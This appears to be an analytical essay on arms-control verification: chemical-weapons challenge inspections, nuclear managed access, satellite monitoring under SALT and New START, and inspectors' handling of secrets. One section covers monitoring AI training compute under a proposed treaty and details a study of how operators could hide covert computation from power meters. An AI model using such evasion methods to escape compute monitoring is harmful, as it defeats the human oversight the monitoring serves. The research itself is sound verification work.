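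The Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection, which requires three quarters of all its members, or 31 states, to vote that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the treaty. The accuser and the host cannot vote. An absent or undecided member in effect helps the inspection go ahead, because only votes to stop it count. Most international bodies, by contrast, do nothing until enough members agree to act.

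The rest of the timetable comes from the treaty annex, reproduced in *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. Its hours are counted from the team's arrival at the point of entry.

| Latest time | Step |
|---|---|
| 12 hours before arrival | The director-general tells the host which site the inspectors want to see |
| Hour 12 | The host starts recording every vehicle that leaves the site |
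| Hour 24 | The host accepts the boundary the accuser drew, or proposes another |
| Hour 36 | The host delivers the inspectors to the boundary |
| Hour 108 | The host lets them inside |
| 84 hours of inspection | The inspectors finish, unless the host agrees to an extension |
| 30 days after the inspection | The inspectors submit their final report |

Arguing about the boundary can take up much of this time. The host may propose a different line, but it must enclose the whole area that the accuser asked for and should follow the original closely. A host may want a wider line to keep inspectors away from sensitive buildings while they wait outside or, if it is cheating, to have more places to hide things. If the two sides still disagree 72 hours after the inspectors reach the site, the host's line stands. The host gains time this way, but by hour 108 it still has to give access within the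 area first requested.

While they wait to enter, inspectors may work in a strip up to 50 metres wide outside the site's boundary. They can photograph and log traffic, test the air, and take samples of soil and waste water. They may check departing lorries, on terms that protect the host's secrets. They may not search people, private cars or anything entering the site.

A host that uses all the time allowed has at least five days between learning which site the inspectors want to see and letting them in. For the first 24 hours, nobody has to record what leaves the site. The host then keeps the log itself until the inspectors reach the boundary, an arrangement that Tucker says the OPCW considers "utterly lacking in credibility". Even with inspectors at the gates, papers and small items could leave in private cars. During a trial inspection at a commercial plant, dozens of vehicles drove out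 at a shift change, and the inspectors could only concentrate on tankers and on lorries carrying drums.

This timetable suits the weapons the negotiators had in mind. *Enhancing the Management and Enforcement of Compliance* (Trapp and Tang, 2021) explains that the talks concentrated on "militarily significant quantities" and hardly touched on assassination. An army preparing to use nerve agent needs a production line, storage tanks and filled shells, which are hard to remove in five days without leaving traces. The timetable is less suited to catching a poisoner, who needs only an amount that fits in a pocket.

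Once inside, the inspectors should begin with the least intrusive methods that might work. They may collect only facts relevant to the suspicion and must not keep anything that turns out to be irrelevant. No inspector may come from the accusing or the inspected state. The accusing state's observer may follow the inspection and make suggestions, but sees only as much of the site as the inspected state allows. The inspected state can also refuse the observer, and the inspectors then record the refusal in their report.

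The inspectors report what they found and must also assess how much access the host gave and whether it was enough to do their job. The host sees a draft within 20 days and may ask the inspectors to keep unrelated secrets out of the circulated version. The Council then decides whether the host broke the treaty and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection.

### What the host may hide and what it owes

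Before the inspectors enter the radar laboratory, the host can lock away sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off the computers and switch off instrument displays. It can insist that the chemists test samples only for the chemicals on the treaty's lists and their breakdown products, so that they don't learn the recipe for the coating. If the site has many buildings or rooms, the host can ask the inspectors to choose a certain number to enter rather than visit them all. In exceptional cases, it can admit only one inspector to an area.

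Whenever the host uses one of these protections, it must make "every reasonable effort" to show that whatever it has covered or closed is unrelated to the suspected violation. It might lift one corner of a cover, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. If the inspectors wonder about a covered tank, the host could uncover the pipes leading to it, or let them wipe the outside to test for traces of nerve agent. The treaty lets a state respect its constitutional limits on searches and protect its national security, but forbids it to use either to conceal a violation.

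Managed access works because an innocent host knows its own secret and can usually find something to show that settles the suspicion without giving the secret away. For example, inspectors can learn that a tank contains no nerve agent without learning the formula of the paint inside. A guilty host has much less to offer because it has to hide what the inspectors came to establish.

Inspectors see less of a site under managed access than they would with full access, but an unexplained refusal is stronger evidence of cheating. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten of every 100 inspected hosts are cheating and that none of the cheats can settle the suspicion. If hosts had to either open everything or refuse, half the honest ones might refuse in order to protect their secrets. Inspectors would then face refusals from ten cheats and 45 honest hosts, so fewer than one refusal in five would come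 from a cheat. If managed access let all but 5 per cent of the honest hosts settle the suspicion, the unexplained refusals would come from ten cheats and four or five honest hosts, so at least two thirds would come from cheats.

Experts at the 2002 workshop that Tucker describes thought a government with filled chemical shells in a building would almost certainly keep inspectors out, because an accusation of obstruction would harm it less than discovery. They advised accusers to expect suggestive evidence, a "whiff of cordite", rather than conclusive proof.

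### Where a cheat can exploit managed access

The calculation assumed that no cheat can satisfy the inspectors. At the workshop, 28 participants from eight countries tested that assumption by working through an imaginary inspection, in which 30 inspectors visited a chemical complex of about 50 buildings in an invented, uncooperative country.

The inspectors had to arrive on four commercial flights. They reached the site 33 hours after the first of them landed, and the host then made them wait outside until hour 108. When they got in, the host had sent the entire workforce home except for one manager, supposedly to make the inspectors' work easier. There was nobody to interview, and some of the keys were hard to find.

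On the third day the host said that the research laboratory did confidential government work. The inspectors could enter only five of its 15 rooms, chosen at random by number. All five were empty. On the way out, the inspectors noticed what looked like a high-security area down a corridor, but the host refused to let them see it because its number had not been drawn.

The sampling formula for nuclear stores shows how weak this check was. If one of the 15 rooms held the evidence, five random choices would miss it two times in three. If three rooms held it, they would miss all three about a quarter of the time. Random choice works better for a row of identical bunkers with one purpose, because a violation large enough to matter would fill several of them. Laboratory rooms differ, and an inspector who can see them can tell which ones look odd. Several participants said the team should have walked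 through the whole building with the doors open before choosing its five rooms.

The host also restricted sampling. It refused to let inspectors test drums that seemed to contain chemical waste, and offered waste water from the treatment plant instead. It insisted on software that hides part of the result. At the strictest of its five settings, the software reports only whether the sample contains any chemical from the treaty's most restricted list. The chemist cannot see which chemical it is, how well it matches the reference, or whether the machine is working properly. The participants preferred to run the full analysis with the host's officials watching. The OPCW estimated that inspectors would have time to collect and analyse only five to seven samples on site.

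A test restricted to listed chemicals will also miss unlisted poisons. The treaty bans any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon, whether or not it is listed. But the Novichok nerve agent used against Sergei and Yulia Skripal in Salisbury in 2018 was not listed until changes to the most restricted list, recorded in the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, took effect in June 2020. Before then, an inspector using the software might have tested a vat of Novichok and received a negative result. The workshop's answer was to send suspicious samples to an outside laboratory, which takes longer and depends on the inspectors already being suspicious.

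By the end of the exercise, the team had seen at least part of every building and found no banned chemical, but still had unanswered questions. The host had refused outright to open the high-security area and had offered only waste water in place of the drums. Its deputy foreign minister called the inspection abusive and demanded compensation for lost profits and bad publicity. The participants concluded that people too often present managed access as a cure-all when it offers inspectors few benefits. Much depends on whether inspectors insist on an alternative that answers their question and report clearly when they do not get one.

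### The nuclear version

The IAEA has its own form of managed access under Article 7 of the Additional Protocol. IAEA staff left it out of the protocol's first draft because existing agreements already let a state limit access in unusual circumstances. But the protocol would open many more places to inspectors, and in December 1995 South Africa asked for a clause on safety and commercial secrets.

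Governments then argued about which secrets should count. Rosenthal and colleagues describe how Belgium added the physical protection of nuclear plants and Germany added knowledge that could help others make a bomb, such as the design of centrifuges. Germany also wanted to cover any classified information, but the Netherlands objected that a state could then label whatever it liked as classified. Some delegations suggested "national security", but the committee rejected that too because governments could interpret it differently. The final text lets a state ask for managed access to stop the spread of knowledge useful for making weapons, to meet safety or physical protection requirements, or to protect commercial secrets.

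The committee also had to decide how much managed access could limit inspectors. An early draft said that managed access must not prevent them from determining that a place contained no undeclared nuclear material or activities. Germany objected that nobody can prove an absence. The IAEA's staff replied that they did not claim to prove it for a whole country, but that it should be possible at a particular location. The final version refers to "credible assurance" of absence. Brazil tried and failed to remove this test and limit inspectors to resolving specific inconsistencies.

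Greece wanted the text to say that the agency decides which activities are necessary for that assurance. The chairman thought this addition was unnecessary because everyone already understood the text that way. The state therefore decides what is commercially sensitive, while the agency decides which activities it still needs to carry out.

The chemical treaty divides these powers less clearly. The host may take the measures it needs to protect national security, a ground the nuclear negotiators found too vague. The workshop's experts thought a host could use a particular technique only if the inspectors agreed, but inspectors who disagree can do little except record their disagreement. The chemical negotiators had reason to give hosts more leeway, because a rival government can pick any place in the country for a challenge inspection, including a codebreaking centre or a submarine base.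 Under the Additional Protocol, the agency chooses the places, and most are connected with nuclear work.

Access is also much faster under the protocol. When the agency tested very short-notice visits to other places on a site where its inspectors were already present, they got in within 15 minutes in 34 of 35 cases. Several delegations wanted at least 48 hours' notice for every visit, and Syria and Saudi Arabia mentioned 72. The protocol also encourages states to say in advance where they will want managed access. The agency reported that this worked easily in the trials and helped to avoid surprises, although South Africa had called it impractical.

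### Why has nobody asked for a challenge inspection?

Tucker found that no member had requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first five years, and no request had been publicly reported by early December 2026. Yet by 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of breaking the treaty, and Cuba had accused the United States of breaking it at Guantánamo Bay. After the Salisbury poisoning, Britain told the Executive Council that Russia had either used a chemical weapon or lost control of one. Britain asked the OPCW to confirm the identity of the poison, but Trapp and Tang note that in the following three years it used none of the treaty's formal procedures for pursuing a suspicion.

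One reason is fear of retaliation, since any state that sends inspectors to a rival's military base can expect a request to see one of its own. The states with the satellites and spies to find a site worth inspecting are large military powers, which have many secret sites themselves.

A failed inspection could also leave the accuser worse off. If the inspectors find nothing, the suspect can say it has been cleared, even if it moved the evidence during the five days before they got in. The workshop participants thought the long wait for a first challenge inspection had made this worse, because everyone would now expect that inspection to expose a clear violation.

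Accusers also worry about exposing their intelligence. They can keep the request vague, but inspectors need precise information to know which of 50 buildings to enter. Council members pass what they hear to their governments, and it tends to leak. Many governments would take a request without prior talks as a "slap in the face", but asking the suspect for an explanation first warns it that an inspection may follow.

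Powerful allies can protect a suspected state more easily after an inspection than before it. Stopping an inspection takes 31 votes in the Council. Once the inspectors have reported, a decision that the state broke the treaty needs two thirds of all the members, or 28 votes, so 14 states can prevent it by voting against it or staying away. The Council can refer a grave case to the United Nations Security Council, but any permanent member can veto action there. An accuser may well get inspectors in and still doubt that anything will follow.

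At the end of 1999, almost a third of the first declarations due from members had still not arrived. Trapp describes how the OPCW habitually treated such failures as problems to fix with advice and training, and avoided calling anyone non-compliant. This got many governments to pass the required laws, but it also made a formal accusation look more extreme. Money was another obstacle to challenge inspections in 2002, because the OPCW had no separate budget for them and would have had to cut routine inspections to pay for one.

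Defenders of the procedure reply that the right to demand an inspection can deter violations even if it is never used. A government planning a secret plant has to assume that a rival may discover it and send inspectors within days. The government must then spend more on hiding the plant or give up the idea, though nobody would be able to observe this effect.

The strength of this reply depends on how likely a request is. The chance of detection is the chance that somebody requests an inspection multiplied by the chance that the inspectors then find the violation. If the penalty is four times the gain, any chance of detection above one in five deters. Inspectors who succeed half the time would then deter a cheat only if the chance of a request were above two in five. After nearly three decades without a request, few governments can think one that likely, unless they believe nothing has warranted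 one. Some officials and analysts were already warning in 2002 that the procedure would lose its power to deter if nobody used it soon. Syria is better evidence of whether it still deters than the absence of requests, which could mean either that deterrence has worked or that governments are unwilling to use the procedure.

### What happened in Syria instead

Syria joined the treaty in 2013, after a sarin attack on the Ghouta suburbs of Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened to bomb the country. The OPCW and the United Nations supervised the removal and destruction of the chemical weapons Syria declared. But new reports of chemical attacks emerged from early 2014, and several governments doubted that the declaration was complete. Every member had the right to request a challenge inspection of any site in Syria, but the threat of an inspection did not stop President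 Bashar al-Assad's forces from using chemical weapons.

The OPCW and its members created new bodies for the purpose. A fact-finding mission, set up in 2014, investigated whether chemical attacks had taken place. A declaration assessment team looked for gaps in Syria's declaration and pressed the government to fill them. From 2015 to 2017, a joint investigation with the United Nations blamed some attacks on the Syrian armed forces and others on the Islamic State group. It ended when Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed its renewal in the Security Council. OPCW members then voted to have the organisation identify attackers itself, and its investigation team began work in 2019.

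These bodies had years to investigate, whereas a challenge inspection has 84 hours. They also did not always need the government's permission, because they could interview survivors and doctors outside Syria and study samples and munition fragments from the places attacked. Based on their findings, the OPCW formally held that Syria had broken the treaty and in 2021 suspended its voting rights. But they learned more about attacks, which leave victims and craters, than about what remained in storage. After the assessment team had questioned Syrian officials for years, the director-general still could not certify that Syria's declaration was accurate and complete.

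Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government invited the inspectors to help clear up the chemical weapons he had left. *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) reports that the inspectors confirmed a discovery in May 2026. The OPCW restored Syria's vote in July, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). By September the Syrian authorities had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, which the OPCW confirmed. Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) describes this as the first such effort since 2014. In November, Syria's state news agency reported that the OPCW's director-general had praised the government's cooperation (Ibrahim, 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*).

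Bombs that still existed in 2026 cannot have been among the weapons that inspectors had confirmed destroyed by 2014, so the governments that doubted the declaration were right. As in South Africa, inspectors made fast progress once a government wanted them to succeed. No procedure had achieved this against Assad's wishes. Even with a willing host, the work depends on money from other members, and Koblentz reports that the United States has stopped paying to find and destroy chemical weapons.

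A challenge inspection might have found the bombs earlier, but only if some government had known where they were and been willing to say so. Assad's officials would then have had at least 24 hours before anyone had to record the lorries leaving the site. They could have moved 42 bombs in that time, though a satellite might have detected the move.

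## What can be checked without entering?

A satellite can photograph a military base without permission to enter. In 1972, neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would have let the other's inspectors into its missile fields, so they designed their first agreements on strategic nuclear weapons around what each could see from outside.

### The bargain of 1972

The two governments signed a pair of agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), or ABM Treaty, restricted defences against incoming missiles. The *Interim Agreement*, usually known as SALT I after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. Neither gave anyone a right of entry. In both, each side promised not to interfere with the other's sensors, for instance by blinding a satellite, and not to hide things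 from them deliberately.

The concealment rule banned only deliberate hiding that interfered with checking these particular limits. Neither side had to change its existing practices for building, assembling or overhauling weapons, so a shipyard that had always worked under a roof could keep the roof. The American delegation saw the risk in this and put on record the importance it attached to the rule at the places where the Soviet navy fitted out and berthed its submarines.

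Either government could ask about an ambiguous event, or volunteer information, through a joint body called the Standing Consultative Commission, which also dealt with unintended interference. A government puzzled by a new roof could therefore ask about it privately, without the public accusation that a challenge inspection for chemical weapons involves.

Both sides gave up little in the bargain, because satellites were already passing overhead and neither country could easily stop them. Each country accepted the other's spying and got legal protection for its own.

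### Limits that a satellite could count

The negotiators had to choose limits they could check with these sensors. A stored missile under a cover looks like any other long object, but a silo is a concrete-lined shaft that takes months to dig and never moves. SALT I therefore limited launchers. The United States had 1,054 land-based launchers in operation, and the Soviet Union had an estimated 1,618 in operation or under construction. Each country could add submarine launchers up to a ceiling, but only by dismantling older launchers.

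Either side could still have put a bigger missile in an old silo, so the two sides agreed not to enlarge silos significantly during modernisation. They defined a significant increase as more than 10 to 15 per cent of the existing dimensions. They could not agree on what made a missile "heavy", so the United States issued its own definition, based on volume.

A large radar can warn of an attack or guide defensive missiles, and a photograph may not show which. The ABM Treaty therefore restricted location, allowing new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outward. An analyst who found one deep inland could call it a violation without working out its purpose. American satellites found such a radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, in 1983, and the Soviet government admitted in 1989 that it broke the treaty.

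Rules of this kind leave out whatever the sensors cannot count. SALT I did not cover missiles on mobile launchers. The United States wanted to ban them because they would be hard to verify, but the Soviet Union refused. The Americans could only declare that deploying them would be inconsistent with the agreement's aims. SALT I also set no limit on warheads. The American Peacekeeper missile, deployed in the 1980s, carried ten, but in a count of launchers it adds no more than a missile with one.

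Later negotiators dealt with some of this through counting rules, which assign a fixed number to something visible. New START, the American-Russian treaty in force from 2011, counted every heavy bomber as one warhead, although bombers normally carry no nuclear weapons in peacetime and can carry several in war. This avoids arguments about what is inside the aircraft, but the total may be far from the real one. Suppose a treaty counts a missile as four warheads when it can carry eight. A country with 100 such missiles would declare 400 warheads and could deploy 800 without changing the number of missiles visible by satellite. Counting each missile as eight would remove that danger, but would include warheads the country had chosen not to deploy.

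### Watching the gate at Votkinsk

By 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union were willing to let inspectors live beside a missile factory, but still not enter it. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (U.S. State Department, *INF Treaty*, 1987) banned both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union had to destroy missiles including its SS-20s, and the United States had to destroy its Pershing IIs and ground-launched cruise missiles. Inspectors could visit listed missile bases to count missiles and watch their destruction.

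At the Soviet plant at Votkinsk, in the Urals, American inspectors had to tell two similar missiles apart inside closed canisters. The plant had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and was still assembling the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the treaty allowed. An official American history, *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, explains that the two had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters and railcars. The SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three. Inspectors had to detect a 20-centimetre difference in the length of the second stage, which was 2.87 metres on the SS-20 and 3.07 metres on the SS-25.

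Up to 30 inspectors could monitor the plant's gate around the clock for as long as 13 years. They could patrol the perimeter but not enter the plant. They had scales, vehicle sensors and equipment for measuring whatever came out. Vehicles too small or too light to hold an SS-20 or its longest stage could leave. If a vehicle was big enough but the plant said it carried no missile, the plant had to show that no large object inside was a missile. When a railcar did carry a missile, the inspectors could measure the canister and X-ray the contents, and eight times a year they could have a canister opened to look inside.

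Soviet inspectors had similar rights at a plant in Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the Pershing II until 1987. The United States no longer assembled any missile that resembled a banned one, but offered the plant for reciprocity.

A dispute over the X-ray machine nearly ended the arrangement. In early 1990 Soviet officials objected to its safety, operating procedures and storage of magnetic tapes. On 1 March the plant sent out a railcar carrying a missile, and the Americans held it at the gate while the two governments argued. On 9 March Soviet officials took it away without a scan, and two more railcars followed. The inspectors had a canister opened instead, and the American secretary of state protested to his Soviet counterpart. Experts from both sides then spent five days at the plant agreeing on new procedures, and the machine was running by the end of the month.

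Gate monitoring protected secrets well because inspectors could rule out most shipments by size alone, without learning how the plant worked. It would work less well at a chemical plant, where the evidence might be small enough to carry out in a pocket. The inspectors at Votkinsk also could not tell whether another factory was making SS-20s, and had to leave that question to satellites and spies.

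The INF Treaty also made satellites more useful. Six times a year, either side could name a base for longer-range mobile missiles. Within six hours the host had to open the shelter roofs, bring out the missiles on their launchers and leave them on display until 12 hours after the request.

All these inspection rights had expired by 2001. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019) records that the treaty lapsed in August 2019, after the United States accused Russia of violating it with a ground-launched cruise missile. Such a missile is much smaller than an SS-20, and a photograph does not show its range.

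### After New START

New START combined satellite monitoring with data exchanges and up to 18 on-site inspections a year. It limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and bombers and 1,550 deployed warheads. Inspections stopped during the Covid-19 pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Those months passed without a replacement for the treaty. The Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reports that Moscow had offered to keep the main limits, while Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control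 Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). In November, as Blinova (2026) reported for the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, the American, Russian and Chinese leaders agreed in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks, but their statement restored none of the limits.

Both countries can still watch each other by satellite, but no treaty limiting their nuclear weapons now requires either to leave the other's satellites alone or to keep its launchers visible. Neither has to supply the declarations that analysts previously compared with satellite images.

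### Satellites with the host's help

*Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025), published by the Federation of American Scientists, proposes restoring the limits without on-site inspections, which Russia opposes. The United States and Russia would resume exchanging data and again promise not to interfere with each other's sensors. They would also help each other observe by satellite, which the paper calls "cooperative technical means".

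The inspecting side would choose a silo and a time, and the host would open its door as a satellite passed. For some missiles, the host would also remove the nose cover so that analysts could count the re-entry vehicles, the cones that carry warheads. Bombers and mobile launchers would have codes painted on them. Radar satellites, which work at night and through cloud, would watch the air bases, and an AI program would find, classify and count the bombers in the radar images. The program would then direct a sharper camera to read the codes.

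Morić and Korda suggest laying chains or compacted sand across the access roads to warhead storage sites. Comparing two radar images can reveal disturbed ground and vehicle tracks that an ordinary photograph would miss, so the comparison would show whether a lorry had crossed the road between the two images. The analyst would learn that something had moved, but would not see inside the bunker.

Satellite imagery works best on missile silos, because digging them moves so much earth. A silo for an American Minuteman missile produced about 1,100 cubic metres. In 2021 researchers outside government found 320 new silos in China, although China had let nobody in to look (Korda 2026, *Eyes in the Sky*). Finding a silo is easier than telling whether it holds a missile. Morić and Korda do not know whether commercial cameras, which resolve details of about 30 centimetres, can reliably show the difference.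 In one picture of a submarine with its hatches open, the bumps in the tubes could be either missiles or protective seals. American spy satellites can resolve details of 10 centimetres or better.

Remote checks disturb a base less than visitors do, so a treaty could allow more of them. Suppose a country has 400 missiles and has put too many warheads on 40 of them. If it must declare how many warheads each missile carries, 18 random checks would find at least one false declaration about 86 per cent of the time, and 28 checks would raise that to 95 per cent. These figures assume that every exposed missile shows its true load.

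That assumption can fail, because a host could put an inflatable dummy in an empty silo or cover a full one to make it look empty. No satellite can tell a nuclear warhead from a decoy of the same shape. Morić and Korda reply that the count still sets an upper limit, since a host gains little by passing off decoys as warheads. That limit holds for the missile on display but does not cover warheads hidden elsewhere. Loading a large Russian missile took about 12 hours, and orbits are predictable, so satellites must pass more often than that to prevent a host from working between passes. They would probably also miss a convoy carrying a few warheads.

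Morić and Korda admit that small-scale cheating could succeed, but argue that cheating on a scale that mattered would need too many vehicles and buildings to stay hidden. Their best evidence is a January 2025 assessment in which the American government concluded with high confidence that Russia had not gone far above New START's limits, even though inspections had stopped years before. But the government had secret intelligence as well as pictures, and could compare both with a decade of declarations and visits. That record will become a weaker basis for confidence as it ages. Morić and Korda are also inconsistent about how well their scheme would work. They promise the same transparency as New START in one place, but elsewhere they expect a lower chance of detecting violations, at least at first.

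On-site inspection had gaps too. New START gave a base an hour to stop movements, and American inspectors saw Russia use that time to drive mobile launchers away.

Commercial satellite images would let a government publicly accuse another of cheating without revealing what its own spy satellites can do. That advantage depends on the public trusting the images. A July 2026 post in the Federation of American Scientists' *Publication Archive* warns of a new Google feature that makes fake satellite images. Inspectors can guard against forgery by getting images directly from several satellite operators, a safeguard newspaper readers don't have.

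The larger difficulty is that checking by satellite can require the government's consent. A government that will not admit inspectors may be willing to open a silo door for a satellite camera, because it controls what the camera can record. If it refuses, the satellite can photograph only the closed door.

### Looking for hidden computation

A data centre is easy to find because it has large buildings, cooling plant that gives off heat and a heavy power connection, but none of these shows what its chips are calculating. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty that would limit the computation used to train AI. The treaty would use power monitoring, among other methods, to locate chips, but Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need continuing physical access at first to check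 what the chips are doing. Outside monitored sites, the treaty would ban keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which is few enough to fit in a cupboard.

Could a meter on the power cable do more? Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, tested how much undeclared work an operator could run without making the reading look suspicious. They start from a simple relation:

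*power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead*

Overhead is the power drawn by idle circuits, cooling and the like. The meter shows only the total, and the operator controls everything that contributes to it. A chip uses less energy to multiply short numbers than long ones, and less again when the numbers are zeros. An operator can therefore run the declared job on data that takes little energy to process and use the energy saved for a hidden job, so that the total matches an honest run on data that takes more.

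The calculation assumes that the meter is accurate and nobody can tamper with it, and that the declared work really ran, in the number format the operator declared. Let *h* be the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work uses. Hidden work, as a share of the same capacity, cannot exceed the smaller of two limits:

*energy limit = [h × (e₁ − e₀) + u] / c*

*time limit = (1 − h) × s*

Here *e₁* and *e₀* are the most and least energy a declared operation might use, *u* is the uncertainty about overhead, spread over the chip's full capacity, and *c* is the least energy a hidden operation might use. The speed ratio *s* is how much faster hidden operations run than declared ones. A bigger declared job makes it easier to hide extra energy use but leaves less time for hidden operations.

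Kimpson and colleagues measured the energies on Nvidia A100 chips in picojoules (trillionths of a joule). For declared work on 16-bit numbers, *e₁* was 2.19 and *e₀* was 1.10. Uncertainty about overhead added about 0.13, and a hidden 8-bit operation used as little as 0.51. According to the manufacturer, the chips do 8-bit work twice as fast as 16-bit work. A cheat can hide the most operations when declared work fills about 42 per cent of capacity. Both limits are then 1.16, so the meter could miss more operations than the chip could perform in the whole period at its declared format.

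That figure assumes that every uncertainty favours the cheat at once, which may be impossible on a real chip. The researchers therefore also built an attack, which used the same energy as an honest run and hid work equal to 41 per cent of capacity. For this chip, the true maximum lies between 41 and 116 per cent of capacity.

An inspector who knows more can lower the upper bound. Each row of the table keeps the conditions above it.

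| What the inspector knows or assumes | Upper bound on hidden work, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| The energy the declared work needs, from running it again on similar hardware at a known chip speed | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much energy as the parts of an AI model that the study measured | 0.071 |
| The chip was warm and in use throughout | 0.059 |

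The low figures depend on conditions that nobody can yet guarantee. Outsiders currently have no way to confirm the chip's speed, and without that confirmation, rerunning the work leaves the bound at about 1. Rerunning it also requires the operator to hand over the job and its data, and a meter outside the building was supposed to make that kind of access unnecessary.

The study covers only single chips, measured with a counter built into the chip, and gives no bound for a whole data centre. If 0.059 held for a centre with 100,000 chips, the hidden work could equal the output of 5,900 chips. The assumption about declared work may matter even more, because an operator who ran a forbidden job *in place of* the declared one could match its power use, and the meter would show nothing wrong.

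### Small objects and unwilling subjects

Watching from outside works when a violation needs something large, fixed or hot. It revealed silos in China and an inland radar in Siberia. It works poorly for a warhead in a lorry, a forbidden calculation in a permitted building or a virus in a freezer, because what is visible from outside looks the same whether or not anyone is breaking the rule. Early in 2026 the IAEA could see vehicles at the Isfahan tunnels, but it could not have learned what was inside without a visit.

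A satellite can be as intrusive as an inspector, even though it stays outside the fence, because a host can limit what an inspector does. The managers at Votkinsk knew who the American inspectors were and what equipment they had. The inspectors had to ask a day ahead to leave their compound, and they went out under escort. When Soviet officials disliked how the X-ray machine stored its tapes, they could delay the scans until the procedures changed. Morić and Korda's scheme would give a host similar control, because the host opens the door and may cover anything the treaty does not concern.

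Ordinary satellite surveillance gives the people below no such control. It can happen without their consent, and they may not know when they are photographed, how sharp the pictures are or who keeps them. A community that refused every inspector could still have its vehicles and gatherings photographed each day, and better analysis might later reveal things in the stored pictures that nobody had originally been looking for. The Soviet Union could watch the United States with its own satellites, but such a community would probably have no way to watch back.

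## What stops inspectors from learning or passing on more than they need?

An inspector who follows the agreed terms still remembers what she noticed in the building. The host can cover a machine, but it cannot control what she later tells her own government or who reads her employer's files. This danger underlies Iran's complaint about misuse of its data. Treaties address it mainly through rules about who may inspect, what they may look for and what they may keep. Engineers have tried a stricter approach, building instruments that never reveal the secret information to the inspector.

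### Rules about people and files

A host can object to particular inspectors. The OPCW sends every member of the Chemical Weapons Convention a list of proposed inspectors, and a member has 30 days to reject any of them in writing. It can also object later, without giving a reason. But once it learns of an upcoming inspection, it cannot remove anyone from the team, because it could use objections to delay the inspection. If a member refuses so many people that the OPCW cannot do its work, the director-general can take the matter to the Executive Council.

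For challenge inspections, the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* requires the director-general to draw teams from a special list of routine inspectors, chosen from as many parts of the world as possible. Each team must be as small as its task allows. On arrival, the team tells the host its mandate, which is the director-general's instructions on what to investigate. The treaty also requires inspectors to use the least intrusive method and keep nothing irrelevant. Both duties depend on the mandate because it defines what is relevant.

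A state must also consent to each IAEA inspector. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its consent for several, and the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said this removed about a third of his most experienced core team there. He protested, but the safeguards agreement allowed it. A host can use this right to keep out suspected spies, but also the inspectors most likely to understand what they see.

Confidentiality rules protect information after the visit. The OPCW classifies the information it receives and shows it only to staff who need it. These staff sign secrecy agreements that remain in force until five years after they leave. The Additional Protocol requires the IAEA to protect commercial and industrial secrets under a system that its Board approves and reviews.

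If an OPCW employee seems to have leaked confidential information, the director-general must investigate and can discipline anyone found responsible. In serious cases, the director-general can also waive the employee's legal immunity so that a national court can try them. A special commission handles confidentiality disputes between a member and the organisation. But the treaty exempts the OPCW itself from liability for leaks by its staff, so a firm that loses a valuable process cannot expect compensation from the organisation. Punishing the employee may deter future leaks, but it cannot make the information secret again, and it does not penalise the government that wanted the information and may have gained from the leak.

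### UNSCOM and the spies

The United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) is the best-known case of an inspectorate that helped its members' intelligence services. The Security Council created it in 1991, after Iraq lost the Gulf War, to eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Iraq had no right to choose its inspectors. Governments lent UNSCOM most of its staff and kept paying them. UNSCOM had no aircraft or codebreakers of its own, so it flew an American U-2 spy plane and relied on tips from national intelligence services. Åke Sellström, a chief inspector for UNSCOM, recalls that most of this help came from the West (Sellström, in *Lessons from Weapons Inspections in Iraq and Syria*).

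Iraqi security units were moving documents and equipment to keep them from the inspectors. From 1996 some inspectors therefore carried radio scanners and recorded the units' conversations, which Israel, Britain and the United States helped to decode. UNSCOM's leaders approved the recording, and it was clearly related to the inspectors' task. But the same units guarded President Saddam Hussein, so a recording that showed how they hid a file might also show where he was spending the night. This is collateral inference, which means learning things unrelated to a rule from data collected to check the rule.

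Scott Ritter, the American inspector who ran the operation, later described it in public. In January 1999 unnamed American officials told the *New York Times* that American spies had worked undercover on inspection teams. In March the *Washington Post* reported that American technicians had hidden listening equipment in the system that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's monitoring cameras, and had used it to intercept Iraqi military communications without telling UNSCOM.

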